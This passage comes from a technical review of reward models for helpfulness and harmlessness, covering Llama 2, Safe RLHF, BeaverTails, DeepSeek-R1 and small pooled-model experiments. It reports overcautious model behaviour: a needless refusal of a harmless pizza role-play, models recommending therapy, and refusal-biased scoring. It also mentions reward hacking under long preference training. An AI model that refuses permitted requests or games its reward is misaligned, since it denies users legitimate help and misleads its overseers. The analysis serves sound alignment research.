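The extra loss term in Meta's safety model used the safe-or-unsafe labels to teach the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, in addition to ranking pairs. Meta used the σ function to convert the scores to values between 0 and 1, and counted a response as flagged if its value was below 0.5. With the extra term, the model flagged 90.4% of unsafe responses, up from 73.0%, while its ranking accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. The term mainly gave the score a usable cut-off, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone does not provide.

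Dai and colleagues built the same idea into the centre of their method. They trained a reward model on helpfulness pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and a second network, the cost model, on harmlessness pairs. A higher cost means a more harmful response. Annotators had already checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The cost model learns from both the rankings and these labels:

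loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ is the cost of the other. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the pair, and the other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

Suppose the cost model gives the full reply to the serial-killer prompt a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05, the two classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the total is 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.05, but the refusal now has a cost of 4, which wrongly classifies it as unsafe, and the total rises to 4.07. The classification terms therefore determine where zero falls on the cost scale. Dai and colleagues describe them as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and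 unsafe.

Both networks started from the same pretrained model, LLaMA-7B, and each was as large as the language model being trained. In the first of three rounds, the reward model ranked 78.13% of test pairs correctly and the cost model ranked 74.47% correctly. The cost model also correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe, but only about 85% in the next two rounds, after researchers had added prompts designed to break the current model. The paper also gives results for "unified" models, which combine data from all three rounds but still use separate networks for helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison doesn't include a model with both attributes on one backbone.

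The cost model had to be trained on both rankings and absolute labels. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the classification terms, the cost would have no fixed zero, and the method would reduce to subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. This is good evidence for combining rankings with absolute labels, but it is not evidence for a second backbone, because a safety head on a shared backbone could use the same loss.

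### Turning two scores into one reward

*Llama 2* includes two examples of disagreement between its reward models. In one, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. The response explains the steps and ends by noting that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In the other, a user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the response refuses. It scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Meta chose these examples to illustrate the disagreement, so they don't show how common it is.

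The scores can also diverge on a harmless prompt. Meta trained six versions of the chat model with different amounts of safety data, then asked each to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. Five versions accepted, and their responses scored between 0.81 and 0.92 for helpfulness and between 0.44 and 0.74 for safety. The version with the most safety data declined and called for respect towards people with other opinions. Its response scored only 0.04 for helpfulness but 0.70 for safety, about as high as the best of the others, so the safety score alone would not have revealed the needless refusal.

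To train the chat model with PPO, Meta combined the scores with a rule that switches between them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then reversed the σ function and rescaled the results to keep training stable and balance them against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In both published disagreements, the reward depends on whether the prompt has a tag. The Ponzi explanation gets a reward of 0.21 with a tag. Without one, it gets 0.98 because its safety score is above 0.15. The refusal about the cars gets 0.95 with a tag and 0.20 without one.

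For prompts without a tag, the 0.15 threshold is the only protection. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe (precision), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). If that recall rate carried over to untagged prompts, 45 of every 100 unsafe responses would still receive their helpfulness score. The threshold is well below 0.5, which suggests that Meta accepted more missed cases to avoid penalising safe responses.

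For tagged prompts, the rule ignores the helpfulness score, so a bare refusal and a refusal that offers useful alternatives get different rewards only if the safety model scores them differently. The 10% of helpfulness data in the safety model's training set may have helped most here, since its benefit appeared on pairs where both responses were safe.

Safe RLHF replaces the switch with a constraint. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as maximising the helpfulness score while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response, so they constrain the average instead:

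maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets a safety margin. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two, when the average cost had to be −3 or less. The average can meet the constraint even when some responses are harmful. For example, if nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a harmful tenth has a cost of 4, the average is −0.5, which satisfies the first-round constraint.

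A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight changes during training. It is written μ here, because λ already stands for the penalty on distance from the starting model. The language model is trained to minimise

−average reward + μ × (average cost + d)

while μ, which can't be negative, moves in the opposite direction to maximise the same quantity. The update is

ln μ_new = ln μ + α × μ × (average cost + d)

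With the first-round settings, μ starts at 1 and α is 0.01. If the average cost is 2, ln μ rises by 0.02 and μ becomes about 1.02. If the average cost is −2, μ falls to about 0.98. These small steps add up as long as the model stays on one side of the limit. Rescaling the two objectives to keep the total weight constant gives safety a share of μ/(1 + μ), which is half when μ is 1 and three quarters when μ is 3.

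Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights by subtracting ν times the cost from the reward, for seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. When ν was 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements, as judged by GPT-4, were still smaller than with the adjustable multiplier. All of these runs used separate reward and cost models, so they compare ways of combining the two scores and don't show whether two networks work better than one network with two heads.

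A separate safety score also has uses outside the reward. To get safer answers to adversarial prompts, Meta sometimes added an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the chat model on the resulting answers with the instruction removed. The instruction could make an already good response vague and preachy, so Meta kept the new version only when the safety model scored it higher than the original.

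### Did separation cause the improvement?

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model well above the original on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But because the baseline is the model before any of this training, the comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, including new data in every round.

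A more relevant comparison used responses from the first round. Dai and colleagues had annotators give one overall preference for each pair and trained a language model on those preferences with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The overall preferences were of lower quality, which could explain at least part of the difference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the annotations, they approved fewer than 80%, compared with at least 90% when annotators judged the attributes separately.

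*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger set of comparisons from the same research group. The group trained several versions of Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 compare each with the original. The table shows how often each trained version won.

| Training signal | Optimisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and cost models | PPO with multiplier | 85.57% | 82.57% |
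| Reward model, and highest output of 14 harm classifiers | PPO with multiplier | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Reward model, and mean output of 14 harm classifiers | PPO with multiplier | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One overall preference | PPO | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Anthropic's public preference data | PPO | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Training with separate models beat training on the overall preference by 20.5 points on helpfulness and 13.9 on harmlessness. However, the two setups differed in their labels, networks and training method. Ji and colleagues attribute the weaker result to ambiguity in the annotations rather than to interference inside the reward model.

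The rows with 14 classifiers show that the quality of the safety signal mattered more here than whether it came from a separate network. These versions kept the helpfulness reward model and the adjustable multiplier, and changed only the source of the safety signal. Harmlessness fell by 18.1 or 23.5 points, to below the level reached with the single overall preference. Ji and colleagues suggest that adding up categories measures severity poorly, since a response that falls into several categories may be no worse than one that falls into a single category.

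*BeaverTails* and *Safe RLHF* probably shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they appear to describe the same models. Both report a reward-model accuracy of 78.13% and a safety-classification accuracy of 95.62%, and their ranking accuracies for the cost model differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. However, one paper gives LLaMA-7B as the starting model and the other gives Alpaca-7B.

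The larger BeaverTails dataset also weakens the case that separate labels always increase agreement. Its annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for a single overall preference in a different round of annotation. They agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a response was safe. This favours using safe-or-unsafe labels alongside rankings, as both founding projects did.

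Besides the overall-preference and separate-label runs described earlier, Ji and colleagues repeated the Safe RLHF training with the older BeaverTails data, which allows a comparison with the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

| Alpaca model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| First, harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
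| Second, helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Second, harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Third, helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Third, harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

With PKU-SafeRLHF data, the separate-label runs won more often in all six rows. But an overall preference from that dataset also beat separate labels from BeaverTails in all six, so changing the dataset could outweigh the benefit of the full Safe RLHF method. The largest gap was 24.8 points, for harmlessness on the second model, while the harmlessness gap on the first model was only 2.4 points. This may be partly because the BeaverTails responses came from the first Alpaca model, while the PKU-SafeRLHF responses came from all three.

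The Peking experiments give fairly good support for separate labels and for a safety score with a fixed zero. None of them compares two heads on one network with two separate networks, so they provide almost no evidence for separate backbones.

### Designs since 2025

Recipes published in the past two years use all three main designs, as well as a fourth that needs no trained reward model. Some large developers still use separate reward models.

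*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model classifies each response on its own instead of comparing two.

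The two models also evaluate different text. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before a final answer. DeepSeek's helpfulness assessment covers only the final answer, to avoid disrupting the reasoning, while its safety assessment covers both. This weakens one advantage of a shared backbone, which can normally process a response once and pass the same vector to both heads, because here it would have to process two different inputs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no comparison with a joint model and does not give interference between the two objectives as the reason for separating them.

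DeepSeek assigns each general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset and scores the response with only the corresponding reward model, so it does not add the two scores. This resembles Meta's prompt tags, but DeepSeek describes no counterpart to Meta's 0.15 threshold, which could catch an unsafe response to an untagged prompt. Both models also had a limited role, because DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic and introduced preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage. It kept this period short because longer training with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking.

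Meta kept separate models and added a third objective in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Users do this for about 0.1% of responses, so the team raised the share of positive examples to 10% in a training set of one million.

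Training separate reward models let Han and colleagues choose the size and data for each one. The helpfulness model had 70 billion parameters, while the safety and Love models had 8 billion each. Helpfulness and safety used preference pairs, and the Love model used yes-or-no labels from real conversations. Each model had its own set of prompts during training, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and between 0 and 0.3 for Love. The researchers found it important for each reward model to score only prompts similar to those it had learned from.

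The Love model's bias illustrates the case for separate outputs. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so Han and colleagues left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to offset the bias. A pooled model would have had only one score for each response, and the heart labels would have lowered it for these refusals. Because the safety model had separate weights, the labels could not damage it, although they could still influence the language model through the combined training. When the team gave Love a weight of 0.3, Love Reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the language model's average helpfulness and safety scores fell.

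The table compares the four designs with separate models.

| Project | Helpfulness labels | Safety labels | Which score sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Pairs with strength ratings | Pairs and safe-or-unsafe labels | Depends on prompt tag and 0.15 threshold |
| Dai and colleagues | Pairs | Pairs and safe-or-unsafe labels | Both, with an adjustable weight on cost |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Pairs judged by a language model | Safe-or-unsafe labels | One score, chosen by the prompt's dataset |
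| Han and colleagues | Pairs | Pairs | One score for each prompt set, with fixed weights between sets |

Three of the four use a different kind of supervision for safety than for helpfulness. Developers may therefore choose separate models partly because they can easily give each one its own data, loss and size, and replace a cost model without retraining the helpfulness model. These practical reasons would hold even if sharing a backbone caused no loss of accuracy.

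Other recent work uses one model for both helpfulness and safety. The 2026 method Pragma-VL, described earlier, puts helpfulness and harmlessness heads on one trained backbone. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) pools 16,080 safety pairs from two datasets with pairs on code, mathematics, instruction-following and social media writing to train a general judge of responses. These examples come from published research and technical reports, so they don't establish which design is most common among the strongest closed models.

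A developer can also score both attributes without training a reward model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a judge, with one set of instructions for scoring helpfulness and another for scoring safety from 1 to 5. For each prompt, the team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained the language model directly on these preference pairs. For safety data, they required the best response to score above 3 and at least one point more than the worst. They also excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

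This system uses the same weights to produce both scores but, as with a frozen backbone, does not update them for either attribute. The team used the safety instructions for its safety-alignment dataset and the helpfulness instructions elsewhere. As in DeepSeek's system, the source of a prompt determined which standard applied, so the judge did not have to balance the two when they conflicted.

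## How well does one score trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness do?

Meta's case for two reward models relied on Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. But Anthropic trained its assistant using a single-score reward model trained on pooled data for both, and larger models handled the conflict better. Pooling looks much worse in Tanwar and Atanasova's 2026 experiments on small models, partly because of how they measure the loss.

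### Anthropic's mixing experiments

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful response. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the losing response in training.

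Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the mix of training data in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. The total stayed at 42,000 comparisons, the number of harmlessness comparisons they had.

Models trained on only one attribute did far worse than guessing on the other, and training on both kinds of data fixed most of this. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them. For the largest models, average accuracy over the two test sets rises steeply as soon as the data includes some of each kind, then stays almost flat. For the smallest models, it climbs gradually to a distinct peak when the mix is somewhere in the middle, so a developer has to get the proportions about right.

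The team also left the data alone and changed the weight on one loss:

loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was higher when λ was 2 or 3 than when it was 1, probably because there were more helpfulness comparisons than harmlessness ones.

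A formula that the team fitted to its helpfulness-only models gives a sense of scale:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters adds 5.8 points. The smallest model therefore lost more from a badly chosen weight than it would have gained from 4,000 times as many parameters. The formula also implies that halving the data lowers accuracy by about one point. An even mix has half the helpfulness comparisons of the all-helpfulness set, so about a point of any drop in helpfulness accuracy comes from missing data rather than interference.

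Bai and colleagues suggest that a pooled model first identifies the kind of prompt and then applies the matching standard, which is the product r·q from the earlier toy example. Another experiment in the paper supports this idea. The team detected harmful prompts by measuring how far a model's internal activations on a prompt lay from its activations on typical helpfulness prompts. Given ten examples of harmful prompts, the detector scored a random harmful prompt above a random helpful one 94% of the time with the 52-billion-parameter model's activations, and 86% of the time with the 13-million-parameter model's. Even the small model's activations therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but in a less reliable form.

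A detector like this may respond more to which dataset a prompt came from than to whether the request is dangerous. In Anthropic's data, the two usually coincide because crowdworkers wrote the harmlessness prompts specifically to cause trouble. But an innocent question can resemble those prompts if it sounds alarming.

The conflict also seems specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When the team added comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. If sharing weights between tasks were enough to cause interference, adding summarization should have caused some too.

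One weakness came from the labels. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the data mostly shows what to avoid and seldom includes a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues think a bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on these prompts. Many of their early language models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A separate harmlessness model trained on the same comparisons would have had this bias too, and Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest the bias would be much stronger.

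### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons. They started from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a newer family whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. On each backbone they trained a helpfulness-only, a harmlessness-only and a pooled model, each with three random seeds, for a total of 54 models. They trained all the weights of every model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

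The pooled data is listed as having 161,000 comparisons. If about 42,000 of those are the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic counted, roughly three quarters are about helpfulness.

They tested the models on 17 helpfulness tests and 8 safety tests from three public benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of items on which each kind of model ranked the right response highest, averaged over the six backbones. The overall averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published results.

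| Test | Right response | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | Refusal | 0.22 | 95.78 | 41.56 |
| Refusals Offensive | Refusal | 18.67 | 99.00 | 87.00 |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.15 | 88.73 | 31.17 |
| XSTest, should refuse | Refusal | 11.51 | 98.67 | 86.08 |
| XSTest, should respond | Answer | 91.36 | 5.76 | 63.91 |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | Refusal | 8.31 | 97.39 | 83.96 |
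| RM-Bench, should respond | Answer | 91.72 | 11.56 | 57.84 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | Depends on prompt | 11.09 | 69.68 | 33.41 |
| Average of 8 safety tests | | 30.5 | 70.8 | 60.6 |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.4 |

Nearly all of the loss from pooling is in safety. The pooled models scored about 10 points lower than the harmlessness-only models on the safety tests, but only 0.9 points lower than the helpfulness-only models on the helpfulness tests. Among the helpfulness tests, the pooled models scored 7 points lower on the easy questions of MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, and 7 points higher on a test of mathematical solutions.

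One would expect this lopsided result when three quarters of the data is about helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the proportions or weight the losses. Anthropic got better average accuracy by doubling or tripling the weight on harmlessness, so the same adjustment might remove some of the 10-point loss.

### When the prompt decides whether refusing is right

The harmlessness-only models score refusals above answers on almost every prompt, as their XSTest results showed earlier, and this raises their scores on most of the safety tests. When XSTest's two halves are weighted equally, the harmlessness-only models averaged 52.2%, the helpfulness-only models 51.4% and the pooled models 75.0%. A model that always preferred refusals, or always preferred answers, would get 50%, so only the pooled models had learned much about when to refuse.

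The result doesn't depend on weighting the two kinds of XSTest pair equally. XSTest has 154 pairs where refusing is right and 250 where answering is right. When every pair counts once, the harmlessness-only models score 41.2%, the helpfulness-only models 60.9% and the pooled models 72.4%. The pooled models also score highest on the RM-Bench safety tests, where the averages are 54.5%, 50.0% and 70.9% in the same order, but those prompts come from XSTest too, so the tests are barely independent confirmation.

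Tanwar and Atanasova reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because of a measure they call behavioural retention:

retention = (items that both the pooled model and at least one single-attribute model get right) / (items that at least one single-attribute model gets right)

The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tests and 0.623 on the safety tests, which the paper describes as low. But these scores are ratios, and the denominator counts every item that either single-attribute model gets right. In effect, they compare the combined model with a system that always picks the right single-attribute model for each item.

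On XSTest the two single-attribute models favour opposite responses, so one of them is nearly always right. The oracle therefore scores close to 100%, and retention is only slightly higher than the pooled model's accuracy. Retention was 0.864 where refusing was right and 0.677 where answering was right, compared with accuracies of 86.1% and 63.9%. The pooled models' retention averaged 0.77 over the two halves, which is higher than either kind of single-attribute model could reach. The harmlessness-only models could score at most about 0.06 on the prompts that deserve an answer, so their average could not be much above 0.53. The helpfulness-only models' limit is about 0.56.

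Retention can also be low when pooling does no harm. On RM-Bench's chat test, all three kinds of model scored close to chance, between 48.7% and 50.1%, and retention was only 0.56. If three models picked independently and at random between two responses, at least one of the first two would be right on 75% of pairs, and the third would be right on half of those, giving it a retention of 0.5.

An oracle that sent every XSTest prompt to the right single-attribute model would average 95.0% accuracy, 20 points above the pooled models. That is a useful upper limit, but reaching it requires knowing which alarming prompts are actually dangerous, and XSTest is designed to make that hard. Having two separate reward models doesn't provide this knowledge, so the developer's combination rule has to supply it.

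### Harmful requests that the pooled models got wrong

Even so, the pooled models did worse than guessing on Refusals Dangerous and Do Not Answer, two tests containing requests that a model should refuse. Guessing would give 50%, but the pooled models got 41.56% and 31.17%, so they scored the wrong response higher on most pairs. A developer who trained a language model on these scores would often reward it for answering dangerous questions.

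It isn't clear why the pooled models did so badly on these two tests when they scored 87.00% on offensive requests. The cause doesn't seem to be how strongly the helpfulness-only models prefer answering, because those models got only 8.31% on the RM-Bench refusals, lower than on Do Not Answer, yet the pooled models reached 83.96% there. Perhaps a plainly worded dangerous question looks more like Anthropic's helpfulness data than like its hostile conversations, so the pooled model scores the responses for helpfulness when it should score them for harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the high score on XSTest's refusals, where many of the questions are also plainly worded.

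Five of the eight safety tests make up the safety part of RewardBench, so their results can be combined into one score. The refusal is the correct choice in 490 of the 740 pairs, so always favouring it would score 66.2%. The harmlessness-only models scored slightly less than that, at 65.1%, and the pooled models scored 62.6%. The pooled models were better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones on XSTest, but they missed so many dangerous requests that their combined score was still lower.

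The pooled models also tended to give smaller gaps between the two scores in a pair than single-attribute models did, even when they ranked the pair correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as weaker calibration. But a model that is wrong more often should give smaller gaps, so small gaps alone don't show that a score is badly calibrated. Bai and colleagues checked calibration directly by comparing the accuracy implied by each gap with the accuracy their models achieved. Helpfulness-only models were very well calibrated, while pooled ones were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than their scores implied.

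### Neurons used for both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the models. For each model, they ranked the neurons (units in the feed-forward part of a transformer layer) by average activation on the data for that model's objective and selected the top 10%. They then ablated these neurons, setting their activations to zero, and tested the model again.

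Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the safety tests in the harmlessness-only models, and by about 7 points on the helpfulness tests in the helpfulness-only models. In both cases accuracy on the other attribute's tests rose, and the paper concludes that these neurons promote one objective while suppressing the other.

About half of the important neurons in the helpfulness-only model were also important in the harmlessness-only model, compared with a 30% overlap when the researchers picked the same number of neurons in each layer at random. They then ablated three groups of neurons in the pooled models. One group was important to both single-attribute models, one only to the helpfulness model, and one only to the harmlessness model. The shared group is less than 5% of all neurons and no larger than either of the others.

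The table gives XSTest accuracy before and after each ablation, calculated from the published changes. The pooled models' starting accuracy differs slightly between the paper's two sets of results.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness-only | Its top 10% | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 52.2 → 52.0 |
| Helpfulness-only | Its top 10% | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 51.4 → 48.8 |
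| Pooled | Its top 10% | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 56.7 |
| Pooled | Shared | 87.3 → 61.8 | 62.3 → 56.5 | 74.8 → 59.2 |
| Pooled | Important for harmlessness only | 87.3 → 82.3 | 62.3 → 68.5 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| Pooled | Important for helpfulness only | 87.3 → 86.5 | 62.3 → 60.7 | 74.8 → 73.6 |

In the single-attribute models, ablation moved accuracy on both halves of XSTest towards 50% and left the average almost unchanged. Any damage that makes the scores noisier would do the same, because noise lowers an accuracy above 50% and raises one below it. The apparent gains on the other attribute are therefore weak evidence that the neurons were suppressing it. The ablation did show that these neurons matter, since removing random ones had less effect.

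Ablating the shared neurons in the pooled models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the safety tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests, whereas ablating either of the other groups lowered it by about a point or less. It also worsened results on both halves of XSTest. If the shared neurons only encoded a conflict between the objectives, removing them should have improved at least one half. They appear to carry much of what the pooled model has learned about when to refuse.

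Tanwar and Atanasova's best evidence of conflict comes from activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They replaced the shared neurons' activations in a pooled model with those from the helpfulness-only model, then separately with those from the harmlessness-only model. A test scored +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

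| Neurons patched | Safety tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Important for one objective only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, for comparison with those | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On the safety tests, the two replacements usually pushed the pooled model in opposite directions, while replacing random neurons did not. On the helpfulness tests, every figure was close to zero. The patching is therefore evidence of a conflict over safety, most likely over how to score refusals, but not of a conflict across everything the models score.

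Part of the overlap between the models may also come from the pretrained backbone that both single-attribute models start from, because a neuron that is highly active on almost any text will appear in both lists. Random selection within each layer doesn't control for this. The researchers tried choosing neurons by how much training had changed them, but those neurons had less influence on the scores.

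A single head could also produce these opposite pushes, because the two objectives may need opposite weights on the same feature, as in the earlier refusal example. Testing whether the neurons themselves conflict would require repeating the patching on a model with a second head.

### Does a larger backbone reduce the loss?

The six small backbones also differ widely in size, which the averages hide, so the next table lists them separately. The first three columns of figures give each model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons of the kind it was trained on, which for the pooled models means both kinds. The last two give accuracy on the 740 RewardBench safety pairs, calculated from the results for each test.

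| Backbone | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Pooled | RewardBench safety, harmlessness-only | RewardBench safety, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 52.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
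| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 73.2 |

The held-out comparisons are the cleanest measure of interference in the paper, because each single-attribute model is tested only on the kind of data it was trained for. In the SmolLM2 family, the pooled model was about 6 points worse than the single-attribute models at 135 million parameters, about 4 points worse at 360 million and about 1 point worse at 1.7 billion. On the RewardBench safety pairs, the largest pooled model was 7 points better than the harmlessness-only one.

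GPT-2 doesn't show the same trend. Its large version has about 774 million parameters, more than twice as many as the medium one, but pooling lowered its accuracy more. Its pooled accuracy also varied much more between random seeds than any other model's. Tanwar and Atanasova used one learning rate for every backbone, which may not have suited GPT-2 large. A poorly tuned run can look like interference, as in the older work on multi-task learning.

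The worst failures also persisted in the larger model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the pooled model scored 69.00% on Refusals Dangerous, against 99.67% for the harmlessness-only model. On Do Not Answer, the pooled model scored 41.18%, still worse than guessing, against 91.67%. These failures don't show in the average over all eight safety tests, where the two models were only 0.4 points apart, because the pooled model's gains on prompts that deserve an answer offset its losses on prompts that deserve a refusal.

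Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, found that joint training made another family of small models perform much worse. She fine-tuned separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, then trained one model on all the data. These models read both responses at once and fill in a masked word that names the better one, so they output a choice rather than a score for each response.

| Models | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
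|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One joint model, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three separate models, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Always favouring refusals would score about 66% on RewardBench's safety pairs. Pan's safety model scored 89.3%, so it had learned when to refuse, and the joint model scored 10 points lower. In this respect, her comparison is stronger evidence of interference than Tanwar and Atanasova's safety averages.

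However, the three larger models have three times as many parameters in total as the joint one. The three smaller models are a fairer comparison because their combined 450 million parameters roughly match the joint model's size. They did better than the joint model on reasoning and chat but slightly worse on safety, scoring 78.4% against 79.2%. Pan also tuned each model's settings separately, and the reasoning models used low-rank fine-tuning, which helped them a great deal. She left tests of the individual techniques to future work.

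Few studies compare pooled and single-attribute models larger than a few billion parameters. *MOSLIM* (2025) trained reward models with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters to classify responses by several preferences and by how strongly each one applied. The larger models' advantage grew as the classification became more complex. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that size helps a model learn several standards at once, but a classifier with several outputs can learn them without combining them into a single score.

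Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model therefore remains the best evidence that a large backbone makes pooling safer. It is old, and the published figures show sensitivity to the mix more than accuracy on conflicting cases. Still, Anthropic's curves and the SmolLM2 results agree. Bai and colleagues warned that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for larger ones. They were discussing how alignment training affects general abilities, but the warning also applies to the SmolLM2 study, whose largest reward model has 1.7 billion parameters.

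### Helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of stronger models

Another way to look for a trade-off is to test whether finished reward models that judge helpfulness well judge harmlessness badly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 19 models, including language models prompted to act as judges. The benchmark covers 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. In its harder format, best-of-N, a model passes an item only if it ranks the best response above every other candidate.

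The benchmark's harmlessness labels also measure more than refusal. If two responses are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher label, so a model that only detects refusals shouldn't do well.

Among ten leading models, the rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was −0.57. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to be competitive at both. They suggest this is because the two goals conflict and because models may learn superficial cues, such as favouring detailed responses for helpfulness and refusals for harmlessness.

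But choosing the leading models can create a negative correlation by itself. Even if the two abilities were unrelated, a model weak on helpfulness would have one of the highest combined scores only if it was strong on harmlessness, so the abilities would look opposed among the leading models. Across all 19 models, those better at one attribute tended to be better at the other, with a rank correlation of about +0.55 on the same best-of-N scores.

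The correlation for the leading models is also unstable. Averaging the best-of-N scores with scores from ordinary pairs gives a correlation of only about −0.2 for the ten models with the highest overall scores. Some language models acting as judges also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, which lowered their harmlessness scores for a reason unrelated to interference in reward-model training.

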